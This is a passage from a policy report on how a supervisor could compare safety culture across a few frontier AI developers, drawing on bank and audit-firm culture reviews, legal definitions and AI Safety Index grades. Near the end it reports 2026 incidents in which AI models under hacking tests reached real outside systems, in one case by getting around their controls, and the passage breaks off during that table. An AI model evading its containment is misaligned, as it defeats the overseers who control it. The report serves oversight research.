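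The published evidence on later changes comes mostly from staff surveys by the Irish Banking Culture Board, an independent body that the banks set up and fund. Its first survey, in October 2018, went to almost 25,000 staff at the same five banks, and almost 60 per cent responded. The *IBCB Employee Survey 2018* reports that 34 per cent of staff had wanted to raise a concern at work in the past year. Fewer than two in five of those who raised one felt that anyone had taken it seriously. The Irish Times reported in *Two in five banking workers fail to speak up on concerns* that more than two in five of those with a concern had kept it to themselves, mostly because they feared that it would count against them or that nothing would happen.

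Irish bank staff gave more favourable answers in later surveys. In 2021, 66 per cent said there was no conflict between their bank's stated values and how it did business, up ten points from 2018, according to The Irish Times' *Public ‘suspicion’ of Irish banks remains as staff see improvements*. The Irish Banking Culture Board's *2023 éist Staff Culture Survey* (2023) puts the figure at 76 per cent. The share who said senior leaders set a good example rose by eight points between 2021 and 2023.

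The results were mixed on the problem of decisions being passed upwards. In 2023, 61 per cent of staff felt able to make decisions, up four points, but only 32 per cent thought people at all levels took part in decision-making, down eight points. Staff also reported that colleagues were referring more decisions to their seniors for approval, much as the examiners had seen in 2018. The share who believed people could speak up about concerning behaviour fell three points to 65 per cent.

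The surveys cannot show whether the Central Bank's review caused any of these changes. The first survey came three months after the review, so there is no earlier result to compare it with. The surveys also cover staff throughout the banks, whereas the review concentrated on executives. The Culture Board changed its survey company between 2018 and 2021, which makes the comparison between those years less reliable. The public's view of banks, unlike the staff's, had worsened since 2018, according to the Irish Examiner's *Bank staff have more trust in their employers*, but by 2023 the Culture Board was reporting a gradual improvement from a very low level.

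Two of the five banks, KBC and Ulster Bank, were leaving Ireland by the time of the 2023 survey, so the Culture Board removed their staff from the 2021 results before comparing the two years. Otherwise, if three banks scored 70 and the two that left scored 50, the group's average would rise from 62 to 70 even though nobody's opinion had changed. One firm's departure would distort a comparison of five AI developers in the same way. A supervisor can correct for this only if it has kept each firm's results separately.

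### Eight audit firms in Britain

Audit is another industry in which a few firms do most of the important work. The *Audit Culture Thematic Review* (2018) by the Financial Reporting Council, Britain's audit regulator, covered the eight firms that had adopted the regulator's governance code, including the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC).

The regulator sent each firm 35 questions and received 605 supporting documents. It interviewed 32 senior leaders and met the outside members who help to oversee each firm. It also surveyed a sample of partners and staff, and about half of them, 300 people, replied. The Institute of Business Ethics, an outside body, ran 24 focus groups with 228 partners and staff. On average, there were three focus groups and fewer than 40 survey replies for each firm.

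In the survey, 94 per cent of respondents said it was clear how they should behave to live up to their firm's values, but in the focus groups, people at every level showed very little awareness of what those values were. They cared about integrity and doing the right thing, but they seemed to have learned this from being auditors rather than from their firm. A regulator who saw only the survey might have concluded that the firms' campaigns to promote their values had worked.

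The FRC often counted how many of the eight firms did some specific thing, and it did not rank them or prescribe a target culture. Four firms gave improving audit quality a prominent place in their firm-wide strategy. Three had no clear assessment of quality when they promoted people below partner level. Counts like these work well in a small industry because a firm either does the thing or does not, so the regulator does not need to estimate how much firms ordinarily vary. A firm that does not assess the quality of people's work before promoting them also knows what to change.

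The regulator also described good practices and named the firms that had them. EY, for example, gave a few awards each quarter for commitment to audit quality, and the previous winners chose the next ones. Mazars had a committee with elected employee representatives to advise its executives on culture. The regulator did not name the firms whose culture it criticised, but it publicly named KPMG when inspections found that the quality of the firm's audits had fallen to an unacceptable level.

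The review found some industry-wide weaknesses. All eight firms had strong procedures for punishing poor work but did less to reward good work, so staff might come to see quality mainly as something to fear. Whenever focus groups discussed regulation, auditors complained that pressure from the regulator made them focus on procedures at the expense of judgment. The regulator promised to investigate whether its methods or the firms' reaction to them were responsible. It could not learn this by comparing the eight firms, because it regulated all of them.

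### Six audit firms in the United States

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of American listed companies, began a culture review in September 2023. The review covered the Big Four, BDO and Grant Thornton as part of the PCAOB's routine inspections of those firms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Opens Probe Into Culture at Six Top US Firms* (2023). Inspectors had been finding more deficient audits since 2020, and the PCAOB wanted to know whether culture was a reason.

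The PCAOB's *Insights on Culture and Audit Quality* (2024) draws on inspection results, the firms' own messages and staff surveys, and interviews with 15 leaders of audit practices and 141 partners in charge of individual audits. Many of those interviewed said that younger staff saw auditing more as a job than a career, or had learned less because of remote work. The PCAOB did not interview junior staff, who might have explained the same problems differently.

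Some questions hardly distinguished the firms. About 98 per cent of interviewees said that their firm encouraged professional scepticism, the habit of questioning what a client says, and about 99 per cent said that its structure did not hinder audit quality. This may be because auditors know which answers are expected, especially when their regulator is asking the questions.

The PCAOB learned more by comparing leaders' views with those of other partners at the same firm. At one firm, the leaders thought they had the right people in the right places, but about 41 per cent of the other partners had concerns about competence or staffing. That is about ten people if the interviews were spread evenly across the six firms. At another firm, partners described tension between long-standing staff and those who had joined through acquisitions, but nothing in the leaders' interviews suggested that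 they knew about it.

The PCAOB also compared its findings on culture with the share of inspected audits that had serious deficiencies. Deficiency rates were lowest at the firms where the most interviewees had spent their whole careers, and highest at the firms where the fewest had. Firms with more centralised and standardised procedures also appeared to have fewer deficiencies. The PCAOB said only that these procedures "may be correlated" with quality. This caution is justified because, with only six firms, the best performers will share many traits by chance. Other differences, such as a firm's size, could also affect both its hiring and its audits.

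Like the other two regulators, the PCAOB did not publish a ranking. It named the six firms it had reviewed but attributed its findings to "one audit firm" or "two audit firms".

Deficiency rates have since fallen. The PCAOB's *Staff Update 2024 Inspection Activities* describes a substantial improvement at the largest firms in 2024. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives a rate of 5 per cent for both Deloitte and EY in the inspection reports published in August 2026. The culture review may have contributed, but the PCAOB was also pressing the firms to improve in other ways.

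The inspections may have changed too. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) raises the possibility that the PCAOB's new board, or the securities regulator above it, wanted milder reports on the largest firms. Earlier, when deficiency rates were rising, some partners at five of the six firms complained that inspections were getting harder, which the PCAOB denied. If results improve or worsen at most firms at once, either the firms or the inspectors may have changed, and comparing the firms will not show which.

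### Lessons from banks and audit firms

The examiners in both industries made up for the small number of firms by collecting a great deal of evidence at each. But the 75 Irish interviews cover only five banks, so they can show fairly well that a particular executive committee was overloaded, but not whether this is unusual for a bank. A supervisor of AI developers could reasonably copy the scale of the Irish review, since a small team could manage 15 interviews and two traced decisions per company. It should expect detailed findings about each company and only a rough idea of what is normal in the industry.

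Each regulator also needed a purpose to judge habits against. The Irish examiners asked whether a habit harmed customers, and the audit regulators asked whether it harmed the quality of audits. A supervisor of AI developers could ask whether a habit makes it harder for people to notice a dangerous fault in a model and act on it. For example, it might trace a decision to release a model and find that the engineers who had doubts heard about the final meeting only afterwards. The supervisor could call this a weakness even if it happened at every developer.

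In both industries, the most informative comparisons were often between groups or sources of evidence within a firm. Leaders and partners disagreed about staffing, and British auditors seemed less sure of their firms' values in conversation than on a questionnaire. A supervisor of AI developers could ask both executives and safety researchers at a company whether anyone there has ever delayed a release because of a safety concern. If the executives remember three occasions and the researchers remember none, the supervisor has a reason to investigate, whatever the answers are at other companies.

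Neither industry offers clear proof that a culture review changes behaviour. The Irish banks' staff were surveyed only after the review, and the audit firms' results depend on how strictly inspectors work. A supervisor of AI developers could survey staff before giving the companies any findings, then repeat the same questions a year or two later. It could also record how many safety concerns employees raise and how quickly managers respond. A rise in reported concerns could mean either more problems or more willingness to report them, so the supervisor would also need to read a sample of the reports.

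## Which AI developers can be compared

The Irish regulator could take its list of five banks largely as given, as could the British regulator with its eight audit firms. A supervisor of AI developers would first have to choose a peer group, the firms to compare a given developer with. The European Union and three American states have each written a legal definition of the most advanced developers, and a supervisor would probably start from these. But lawmakers wrote the definitions to decide who owes certain duties, and companies that owe the same duties may have little else in common.

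### Legal definitions of the most advanced developers

All four laws count the arithmetic operations that a company uses to train a model. The EU's AI Act sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*. The Act presumes that a model above the threshold poses "systemic risk", its term for the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models, though the company can argue that its model does not. The European Commission may change the threshold. It can also classify a model as posing systemic risk because of how many people use it or which tools it can access, according to the Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The Act has no revenue test and applies to anyone who places such a model on the EU market, wherever they are based.

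California, Illinois and New York set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and count later fine-tuning as well as the original training. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives the Californian figures, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same ones. The states reserve their heaviest duties for "large" frontier developers, with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Illinois and New York explicitly include the revenue of affiliated companies. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the three definitions materially identical. A developer covered by the Californian or New York law will almost certainly be covered by the Illinois law too if it operates in Illinois.

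The European and American definitions differ on models that are not on sale. In Illinois, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model above the threshold. The EU's rules apply once a company places a model on the market. A company that trained a very capable model and used it only for its own research could fall under the Illinois definition but outside the European one. Most such companies will already have another large model on sale, so the difference probably affects few of them. But it might affect a new laboratory working towards its first release, which a supervisor interested in safety culture would want to see early.

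New York has already changed which companies count as large developers. The version of the law that the governor signed in December 2025 defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million in total on computing for frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced spending with revenue. A laboratory that has spent $300 million on training and sold nothing would have been a large developer under the old rule but isn't one now. A company with $2 billion in revenue, whose only model above 10²⁶ operations cost $80 million to train, would count only under the new rule.

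The earlier version also had a lower cost threshold for models that a company had trained on the output of someone else's frontier model, which can cheaply reproduce much of that model's ability. The amended definition omits this threshold. Lawmakers may have good reasons to spare low-revenue companies the paperwork, but those reasons are weaker grounds for excluding them from a comparison of safety culture, because a laboratory with no sales can still train a dangerous model.

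### How many companies the laws cover

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no official public count of the companies covered by any of the four laws. Law firms and journalists have named some of them, which gives a minimum number for each law.

| Law | Threshold (operations) | Revenue test for the heaviest duties | Companies named so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | none | at least 2: OpenAI and Anthropic (inferred, November 2026) |
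| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | over $500 million | at least 3: the same as Illinois (inferred, July 2026) |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | over $500 million | at least 3: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (July 2026) |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | over $500 million | at least 2: OpenAI and Anthropic (November 2026) |

McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* (2026) gives the companies listed for Illinois as examples of those the law is likely to affect. For New York, Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) names two companies that must register through a portal the state opened on 10 November. The European entry is inferred from questions about escaped AI agents that the Commission's AI Office sent to both companies that month. The Californian entry is based on the matching thresholds.

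The true European group is almost certainly larger than the American ones. Its threshold is ten times lower and it has no revenue test, so it should include nearly every large developer in the three states that also sells in Europe, along with some smaller companies. The Commission should know who they are, because providers must notify it of models above the threshold (European Commission, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*). It must also publish a current list of these models, subject to the protection of confidential information (European Commission, *Article 52*). But if one company has four models on that list and another has one, a supervisor still has only two companies to compare.

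Illinois may produce the first official count of companies. From 1 January 2027, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois, and the state's emergency management agency must publish a list of those that have filed. New York requires registration by the same date. For now, advocates of dedicated supervision use an estimate of three to six American companies at the frontier. This fits the names in the table but leaves out companies from other countries.

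### The nine companies in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on safety about twice a year. The fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the main existing comparison of frontier developers. It covers nine companies: five with American owners, three from China and one, Mistral, from France.

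The institute chose the companies partly from a public leaderboard of models on 11 April 2026. It also considered whether a company was still investing in frontier models, and it wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model among the leaders that day, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its continued research. DeepSeek released a new model after the selection date. If the institute had chosen in a different month or used a stricter rule, it could easily have ended up with eight companies.

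To grade them, the institute collected public documents, news reports and test results up to 3 June. It also sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied, while Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. Staff sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

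Seven outside experts then gave letter grades by domain, each in the domains they knew. They graded the companies against absolute standards rather than ranking them, and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains. On its scale, an A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F 0.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score | Governance and accountability | Answered the survey |
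|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B | yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C | yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C- | yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F | yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- | no |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F | no |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | no |
| Mistral | not included | F | 0.33 | F | no |

Letter grades can make small differences look important. The index gives OpenAI a C in its tables but a C+ in one passage of its text. The C matches the way the institute rounds other scores. Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+ because a B- starts at 2.7. OpenAI's 2.28 is 0.02 points below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and its apparent decline since winter depends on that gap.

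Some of the other changes are also hard to interpret. The institute kept 35 indicators from the winter edition and added two, on how companies respond to serious safety incidents and on military uses of AI. Both new indicators belong to the current harms domain, so a company's grade there could fall even if its conduct had not changed. The panel also gained a member. xAI, which dropped from fourth place to seventh, answered the winter survey but not this one, so the experts had less information from the company itself.

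The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places, with an average score of 1.83, against 0.58 for the other four. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer questions about it. But answering also helps a grade directly, because it gives the experts evidence they would otherwise lack and because taking part in the survey is one of the 37 indicators. A supervisor that could require answers would remove this difficulty, much as the Irish examiners did by making their survey compulsory.

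### What the index measures and what it misses

Most of the index covers things an outsider can look up, such as whether a company has published a safety framework, let outsiders test a model before release, or scored well on a safety benchmark. The institute acknowledges that companies control most of this information and that it can't verify their claims. It often can't tell a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. It also concedes that its method "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture".

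One indicator deals directly with culture. It covers whether employees feel they can safely report concerns about AI, which the experts judge from leaders' behaviour, third-party evidence and past incidents. If they weighted the four governance indicators equally, this one would make up about 4 per cent of the overall grade. A second indicator, on risk governance, includes a safety-oriented culture among several other topics. In its survey, the institute asks companies 16 questions about their whistleblowing policies, but it does not ask employees whether they trust those policies.

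The experts found evidence that policies and practice differ. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but they marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticising it and for other attempts to suppress dissent. They also thought that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud did not match their policies. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some experts found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation. There may be no reports because staff have had nothing to complain about, because they are afraid to complain, or because no journalist has asked them. Companies whose employees talk to the press may therefore look worse than those whose employees don't.

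Other published ratings have much the same limitation. The institute lists several:

- SaferAI, a nonprofit, rates companies' published safety frameworks and last updated its ratings in July 2026.
- AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, evaluates what leading companies do to avert catastrophic risks. He last updated it in September 2025.
- Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measured how much developers disclose, in editions from October 2023 and May 2024.
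- An OECD report of September 2025 compares what companies disclosed under a voluntary scheme of the G7 countries.

These ratings are also less independent than they look. The institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and used SaferAI's evidence, though its own experts assigned the scores. High ratings from both for a company's framework are therefore less reassuring than high ratings from two separate investigations would be.

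To compare culture, a supervisor would need staff surveys, interviews and observation like those DNB and the Central Bank of Ireland used at banks. The index can help the supervisor choose questions. For example, it criticizes OpenAI for letting its leadership override the internal group that advises on safety. The supervisor could ask members of that group how often this has happened, whether they expected it, and whether it changed what they said at the next meeting. At a company with no such group, the supervisor could ask who would normally object to a release and what happened the last time somebody did.

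The Illinois law will provide some more evidence for comparing developers. Large developers must give employees who work on serious safety risks an anonymous way to report dangers internally. They must give anyone who makes a report monthly updates on their response, and share reports with their directors at least every quarter. A supervisor could ask every developer how many reports it received and how soon it acted on them, although the law doesn't require companies to send these figures to the state. From 2028, outside auditors must assess whether the managers responsible for safety have real authority, and companies must publish the audit report with redactions.

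### A larger group or a more similar one

The index also shows how much the choice of peer group can change a result. Meta scored 1.32, slightly above the 1.27 average of the other eight companies but well below the 1.90 average of the other four with American owners. The averages are this report's own calculations from the institute's scores. Both comparisons are valid, but the first is with developers around the world, including several that publish very little, and the second is with companies that face similar laws and investors.

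A larger group shows a supervisor more of what developers do and reduces the effect of one unusual company. In the American group of five, xAI's low score alone lowers the average of Meta's comparators from 2.32 to 1.90. But as the group grows, its members usually have less in common. If survey results show that engineers at a Chinese developer rarely contradict their managers, the supervisor can't easily tell whether the engineers are afraid, prefer to disagree in private, or understood the translated question slightly differently. Adding that company may make the spread of results look wider without showing what is normal for an American laboratory.

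The institute tried to reduce this problem by giving its experts background on Chinese regulation, so that they would not judge Chinese companies only by Western habits of public disclosure. This should help when comparing documents, but it would help less with a staff survey, where people's willingness to criticise their employer also depends on what they think will happen to their answers.

A supervisor can use different comparison groups for different purposes. It can look for good practices among all nine companies, because a useful habit at Z.ai might work at OpenAI even if the two are very different. To judge whether a result is unusual, it should use the companies most similar to the one it is assessing. If there are only two or three of those, it should admit that it does not know what is usual. It should also choose the group before it sees the results. Otherwise, an official who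 already suspects Meta could pick the American average to make it look worse, or Meta's lawyers could pick the worldwide average to make it look better.

### Laboratories and divisions of larger companies

OpenAI and Anthropic are companies built around their AI models, while Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud belong to Google and Alibaba, which have many other sources of revenue. This makes little difference under the laws, because they count the revenue of affiliates. A small laboratory with a rich parent company therefore qualifies as a large developer as readily as an independent company with the same total revenue.

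Whether a developer is an independent laboratory or a division of a larger company affects whom an examiner of its culture needs to interview. At an independent laboratory, the people who train a model, test it and decide to release it usually answer to the same chief executive and board. In a division, researchers may raise doubts about a model while managers elsewhere in the company decide whether to put it into a search engine or an office program. The AI Safety Index reports that it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release independently of the executives. An examiner who interviewed only people in the division might learn that they discussed their doubts carefully but never find out whether the discussion had any effect.

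A supervisor could survey only the people who train, test, secure and release the models at each developer, wherever they sit in the organisation. Google employs many people who have nothing to do with frontier models, and the supervisor would learn little from their answers about how the company handles a dangerous fault in such a model. APRA compared underwriters with underwriters for the same reason. Identifying the right people takes work, because job titles differ and a safety engineer at one company may do what a product manager does at another.

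Commercial pressure may differ too. A laboratory whose income depends on its next model has a strong reason to release it on time, whereas a parent company with other income can more easily wait. But a division of such a company may have promised the model to a dozen product teams that have planned launches around it. The supervisor should ask staff about the pressure they feel rather than infer it from the company's structure.

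### Closed and openly released models

Some developers keep a model on their own servers and give customers access to it. If users get it to help with a cyberattack, the developer can see some of what they are doing, block accounts, change the safeguards or withdraw the model. Other developers publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Anyone can then copy and alter the model, and the developer cannot recall those copies.

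The same question about safety culture can mean different things at developers that keep their models closed and those that release them openly. For example, a supervisor might measure how quickly staff respond to reports of misuse, which is sensible for a closed model. A company that has released its model openly may be able to do little even if it responds within the hour, so its culture matters most in the weeks before release, when people can still object. Examiners could compare that stage at both kinds of developer by tracing who tested the model, who had doubts and whether the decision-makers heard them.

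The same problem affects the AI Safety Index. One of its indicators covers whether a company prevents people from removing a model's safeguards through further training. A developer that publishes its weights can hardly prevent this, however conscientious its staff are. The lower grade therefore reflects a decision about how to distribute the model, and a supervisor shouldn't treat it as evidence about how people in the company speak to one another. Critics of open release may still consider the grade deserved, since the risk is real.

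Open release also overlaps with other differences between developers. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, all known for releasing models openly, are in the bottom five. None is American, and three did not answer the institute's survey. Nine companies are too few to tell whether open release, the local legal system, reluctance to disclose or weaker safety work explains most of their low scores. Some developers release one model openly and keep another closed, so a supervisor may learn more by comparing those two decisions within one company.

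### Companies beyond a supervisor's reach

A law can apply to a company even if the supervisor will never enter its offices. The EU's rules cover foreign providers that sell in the Union. New York's rules apply to models that a company develops, deploys or operates wholly or partly in the state, even if its headquarters are elsewhere, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). On paper, either government could have a broad international group of developers to compare.

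A government can demand a document from abroad much more easily than it can sit in on a meeting there. An official in Albany could require a Chinese developer to file a safety framework if New Yorkers use its model. To interview 15 of its managers in China, the official would need the company's cooperation and probably that of the Chinese authorities. Employees might reasonably worry about who else would read the interview notes. The Commission has the same difficulty, to a lesser degree, with the American developers, whose most important staff are mostly in California.

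A supervisor will usually be able to compare more developers on their documents than on their culture. It could add developers to the culture comparison by working with foreign authorities, as the Central Bank of Ireland did with DNB, provided that they all used the same questions and could share the answers. Until then, it can use what companies beyond its reach have published, but it should not include them in a culture comparison on that basis. If the result for Anthropic is based on interviews and the result for DeepSeek only on a website, the difference between them may come entirely from the method.

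### Mergers and new entrants

The membership of a small group can change quickly, sometimes without anybody training a new model. Suppose a laboratory with $40 million in revenue has trained a model above 10²⁶ operations, and a retailer with $5 billion in revenue buys the laboratory. The retailer's revenue now counts, so the laboratory becomes part of a large frontier developer and the group gains a member. If the buyer is already a member, the number stays the same. If two members merge, the group loses one.

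After a merger, the supervisor should keep the results for the two laboratories separate for some time. Their engineers will not adopt the same habits immediately, and separate results would show which habits spread. Officials would learn of the sale because Illinois and New York both require a new disclosure statement when ownership of a frontier model changes. Illinois also asks privately held developers to name everyone who owns 5 per cent or more. A supervisor could use this to check whether one developer has a large stake in another, in which case the two may be less independent as comparators than they appear.

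New companies can join the group late because the revenue test uses the previous calendar year. A company whose sales first pass $500 million in March 2027 would not become a large developer until January 2028, when its staff might already have been training frontier models for two years. A supervisor could invite it to take part earlier, but without a legal duty the company might decline, as four companies did with the institute's survey.

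A group's average changes when a member joins or leaves. In the summer 2026 index, including Mistral lowers the average from 1.39 for the other eight companies to 1.27. To follow the industry over time, a supervisor should date each list of members and compare only the firms that appear in both years, as the Irish Banking Culture Board did when two banks were leaving. It should report a newcomer separately, at least until it has a second result for that firm.

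## What a comparison of five firms can show

Suppose a supervisor surveys the relevant staff at five developers. If more staff answer, it can estimate each firm's score more precisely. But it has to infer what is normal from the reference distribution, the spread of results across comparable firms. The quality of that inference depends on the number of firms, and the supervisor can't increase the number of frontier developers.

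The survey scores in this section are invented. The calculations use standard statistical formulas, not any supervisor's published method.

### How precisely a survey measures a firm

At one developer, 62 per cent of respondents say they would report their own mistake the same day. At another, 70 per cent do. Whether this gap means anything depends on the margin of error:

margin = 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

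Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of respondents. If the two workforces felt the same, chance would produce a gap larger than the margin only about 5 per cent of the time. With 100 respondents at each firm, the margin is about 13 points, so the supervisor cannot tell whether the firms differ. With 1,000 at each, the margin is about 4 points, and the eight-point gap is very probably real.

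The formula assumes that the respondents are a random sample from a much larger workforce. A developer may have only 500 people who train, test, secure and release its models. If 400 of the 500 respond at each firm, the formula gives a margin of 6.5 points, but the correct figure is about 3, because few people are left whose answers could change the result.

This correction still assumes that the 100 people who did not reply resemble the 400 who did. If they don't, the true share could be anywhere from 50 to 70 per cent at a firm where 62 per cent of respondents agreed. At a small firm, the supervisor should therefore worry more about who did not reply than about the margin of error.

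Even a perfect survey of both firms would not show whether 62 per cent is low for an AI developer, because that depends on the results at other firms.

### One low score among five

Suppose 1,000 people at each of five developers answer a survey, and the firms score 78, 74, 72, 70 and 46. The mean is 68. The standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from their mean, is 12.6 points. The lowest-scoring firm is 22 points, or 1.74 standard deviations, below the mean.

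A common rule of thumb treats a result as unusual if it lies more than two standard deviations from the mean. This rule can never identify an unusual firm in a group of five, because no member of a group of n firms can lie more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the group's mean, and for five firms this limit is 1.79. The rule therefore classes the last firm as ordinary, although it scored 24 points below its nearest rival.

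The limit exists because a very low score lowers the mean and increases the standard deviation. If nobody at the last firm had agreed, its score of 0 would still be only 1.78 standard deviations below the mean. With six firms the limit rises to 2.04, so the rule could work, but only barely.

The supervisor can avoid this problem with a leave-one-out comparison, which compares a firm with the mean and standard deviation of the other firms. The other four firms have a mean of 73.5 and a standard deviation of 3.4 points. The last firm is 27.5 points below that mean, or about 8 standard deviations.

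This comparison also needs large surveys. If only 100 people had answered at each firm, chance differences in who replied would typically move each score by more than 4 points. The 3.4-point spread among the four comparators could then be due entirely to chance, and the supervisor would know almost nothing about how much the firms really vary.

### How low a score has to be

A difference of eight standard deviations would normally be conclusive, but the supervisor has estimated the standard deviation from only four scores. If firms' scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the true standard deviation could plausibly be from about 2 to 13 points. The same estimate of 3.4 from sixty firms would narrow the range to about 2.9 to 4.2.

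The threshold for calling a firm unusual has to allow for this uncertainty. With k comparators, it is t × √(1 + 1/k) standard deviations. Here t comes from Student's t distribution and is larger when there are fewer comparators, and the square root accounts for uncertainty about the comparators' mean. In the table, both groups are assumed to have the same mean and standard deviation.

| | 4 comparators | 60 comparators |
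|---|---|---|
| Threshold for one firm chosen in advance | 3.56 standard deviations | 2.02 standard deviations |
| Scores low enough to count as unusual | below about 61 | below about 67 |
| Threshold when testing every firm | 6.53 standard deviations | 3.56 standard deviations |
| Scores low enough to count as unusual | below about 51 | below about 61 |

If the last firm had scored 62 instead of 46, it would lie 3.37 standard deviations below the others' mean. A supervisor who had chosen this firm in advance could call that score unusual if there were sixty other firms to compare it with, but not if there were only four, even though the firm's staff had given the same answers in both cases.

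The higher thresholds in the table matter because a supervisor usually wants to know whether any firm stands out. If it tests each of five ordinary firms at the 5 per cent level, it will wrongly single out at least one in about a quarter of its reviews. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests, so the supervisor tests each of the five firms at the 1 per cent level. A score of 46 still stands out at that level, but a score of 62 does not, and it would not stand out in the larger group either if the supervisor tested all 61 firms.

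A supervisor may use the lower threshold for a firm that it had reason to examine before it saw any results, for example because an employee had complained. It should record the reason beforehand. Otherwise it will be tempted to pick the firm with the lowest score and then justify the choice with an old concern.

All these thresholds assume that scores are normally distributed, which nobody can check with four scores. Survey scores might instead cluster near the top, with an occasional very low score at a firm that has just cut jobs. A score of 46 would then be less surprising than the formula implies. Without assuming a particular distribution, the supervisor can say only that if all five firms are alike, each has a one in five chance of scoring lowest. The group would need 20 firms for that chance to fall to 5 per cent.

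Leave-one-out comparison also fails when two firms are weak. If the firm that scored 70 had scored 50, the results would be 78, 74, 72, 50 and 46. The firm on 46 would then be only 1.8 standard deviations below the mean of the other four, because the firm on 50 lowers that mean and widens the spread. Neither weak firm would come near the threshold. The two groups are obvious from the list, so a supervisor should always look at the scores before relying on a test.

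If the five developers make up the whole industry, the supervisor can compare them as they are now without treating them as a sample. It knows that one firm scored 24 points below the next, give or take the survey's margin of error. But it also wants to know whether such a gap suggests that something is wrong or whether sound firms may differ this much. Answering that requires knowing how much sound firms vary, and five results from one point in time are little evidence of that.

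### Why somebody always comes last

A ranking hides most of this uncertainty. Suppose five developers have identical cultures, and 72 per cent of all staff at each would agree with a statement. If 100 people answer at each firm, the highest and lowest scores will differ by about 10 points on average, purely by chance. With 1,000 respondents at each, the average gap is still about 3 points, which is enough to produce a ranking with a best and a worst firm.

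Repeating the survey helps separate luck from real differences. If the five firms are identical, the chance that the same firm comes last in two independent surveys is one in five, and in three it is one in 25. A firm that keeps coming last probably differs from the others. As with APRA's quartiles, though, its rank doesn't show how large the difference is or whether the firm's culture is poor.

### Good practices that the group may not contain

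A small group is also less likely to contain an uncommon good practice. Suppose one firm in ten has a useful habit, such as a monthly meeting where engineers review decisions they now regret. The chance that a group of n firms contains at least one such firm is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 41 per cent for five firms and 99.8 per cent for sixty.

A comparison of five firms mainly misses rare practices. If half of all firms have a habit, a group of five will include at least one example 97 per cent of the time. A supervisor of five developers will therefore learn about most of the common practices, but has a less than even chance of seeing one that only one firm in ten has discovered. The odds are worse if the developers tend to copy one another, because the calculation assumes that each adopts its habits independently.

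### Failings that every firm shares

If every score in the invented example fell by 20 points, the firms would score 58, 54, 52, 50 and 26. Their order and the distances between them would not change, and the last firm would still be about 8 standard deviations below the others. Yet at three of the other four firms, only about half the staff would now agree that they could report a mistake, and the comparison would not show this decline.

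Some people inside the industry believe that it has a common failing of this kind. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in autumn 2026 and argued that the companies building AI are not nearly careful enough and that culture needs attention as well as rules and laws. The blogger thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, quotes him at length and agrees, but also thinks that Anthropic works much harder at its culture than other developers. Both can be right, since a firm can be better than its competitors and still fall short. However, Robinson knows OpenAI from the inside, so his account is weaker evidence about habits at companies where he did not work.

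### One contractor's mistake at four developers

The incidents of 2026 show how a shared failing can look like several separate ones. During tests of their hacking ability, models from four developers got into other organisations' real computer systems. The companies' own accounts point to different causes, although news reports often presented the incidents as a series of independent escapes.

| Who ran the test | Whose models were involved | How they reached the internet |
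|---|---|---|
| Irregular, a testing company | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google | a misconfiguration left a connection open |
| UK AI Security Institute | OpenAI and Anthropic | the institute allowed access on purpose |
| OpenAI | OpenAI | the models got around the controls |

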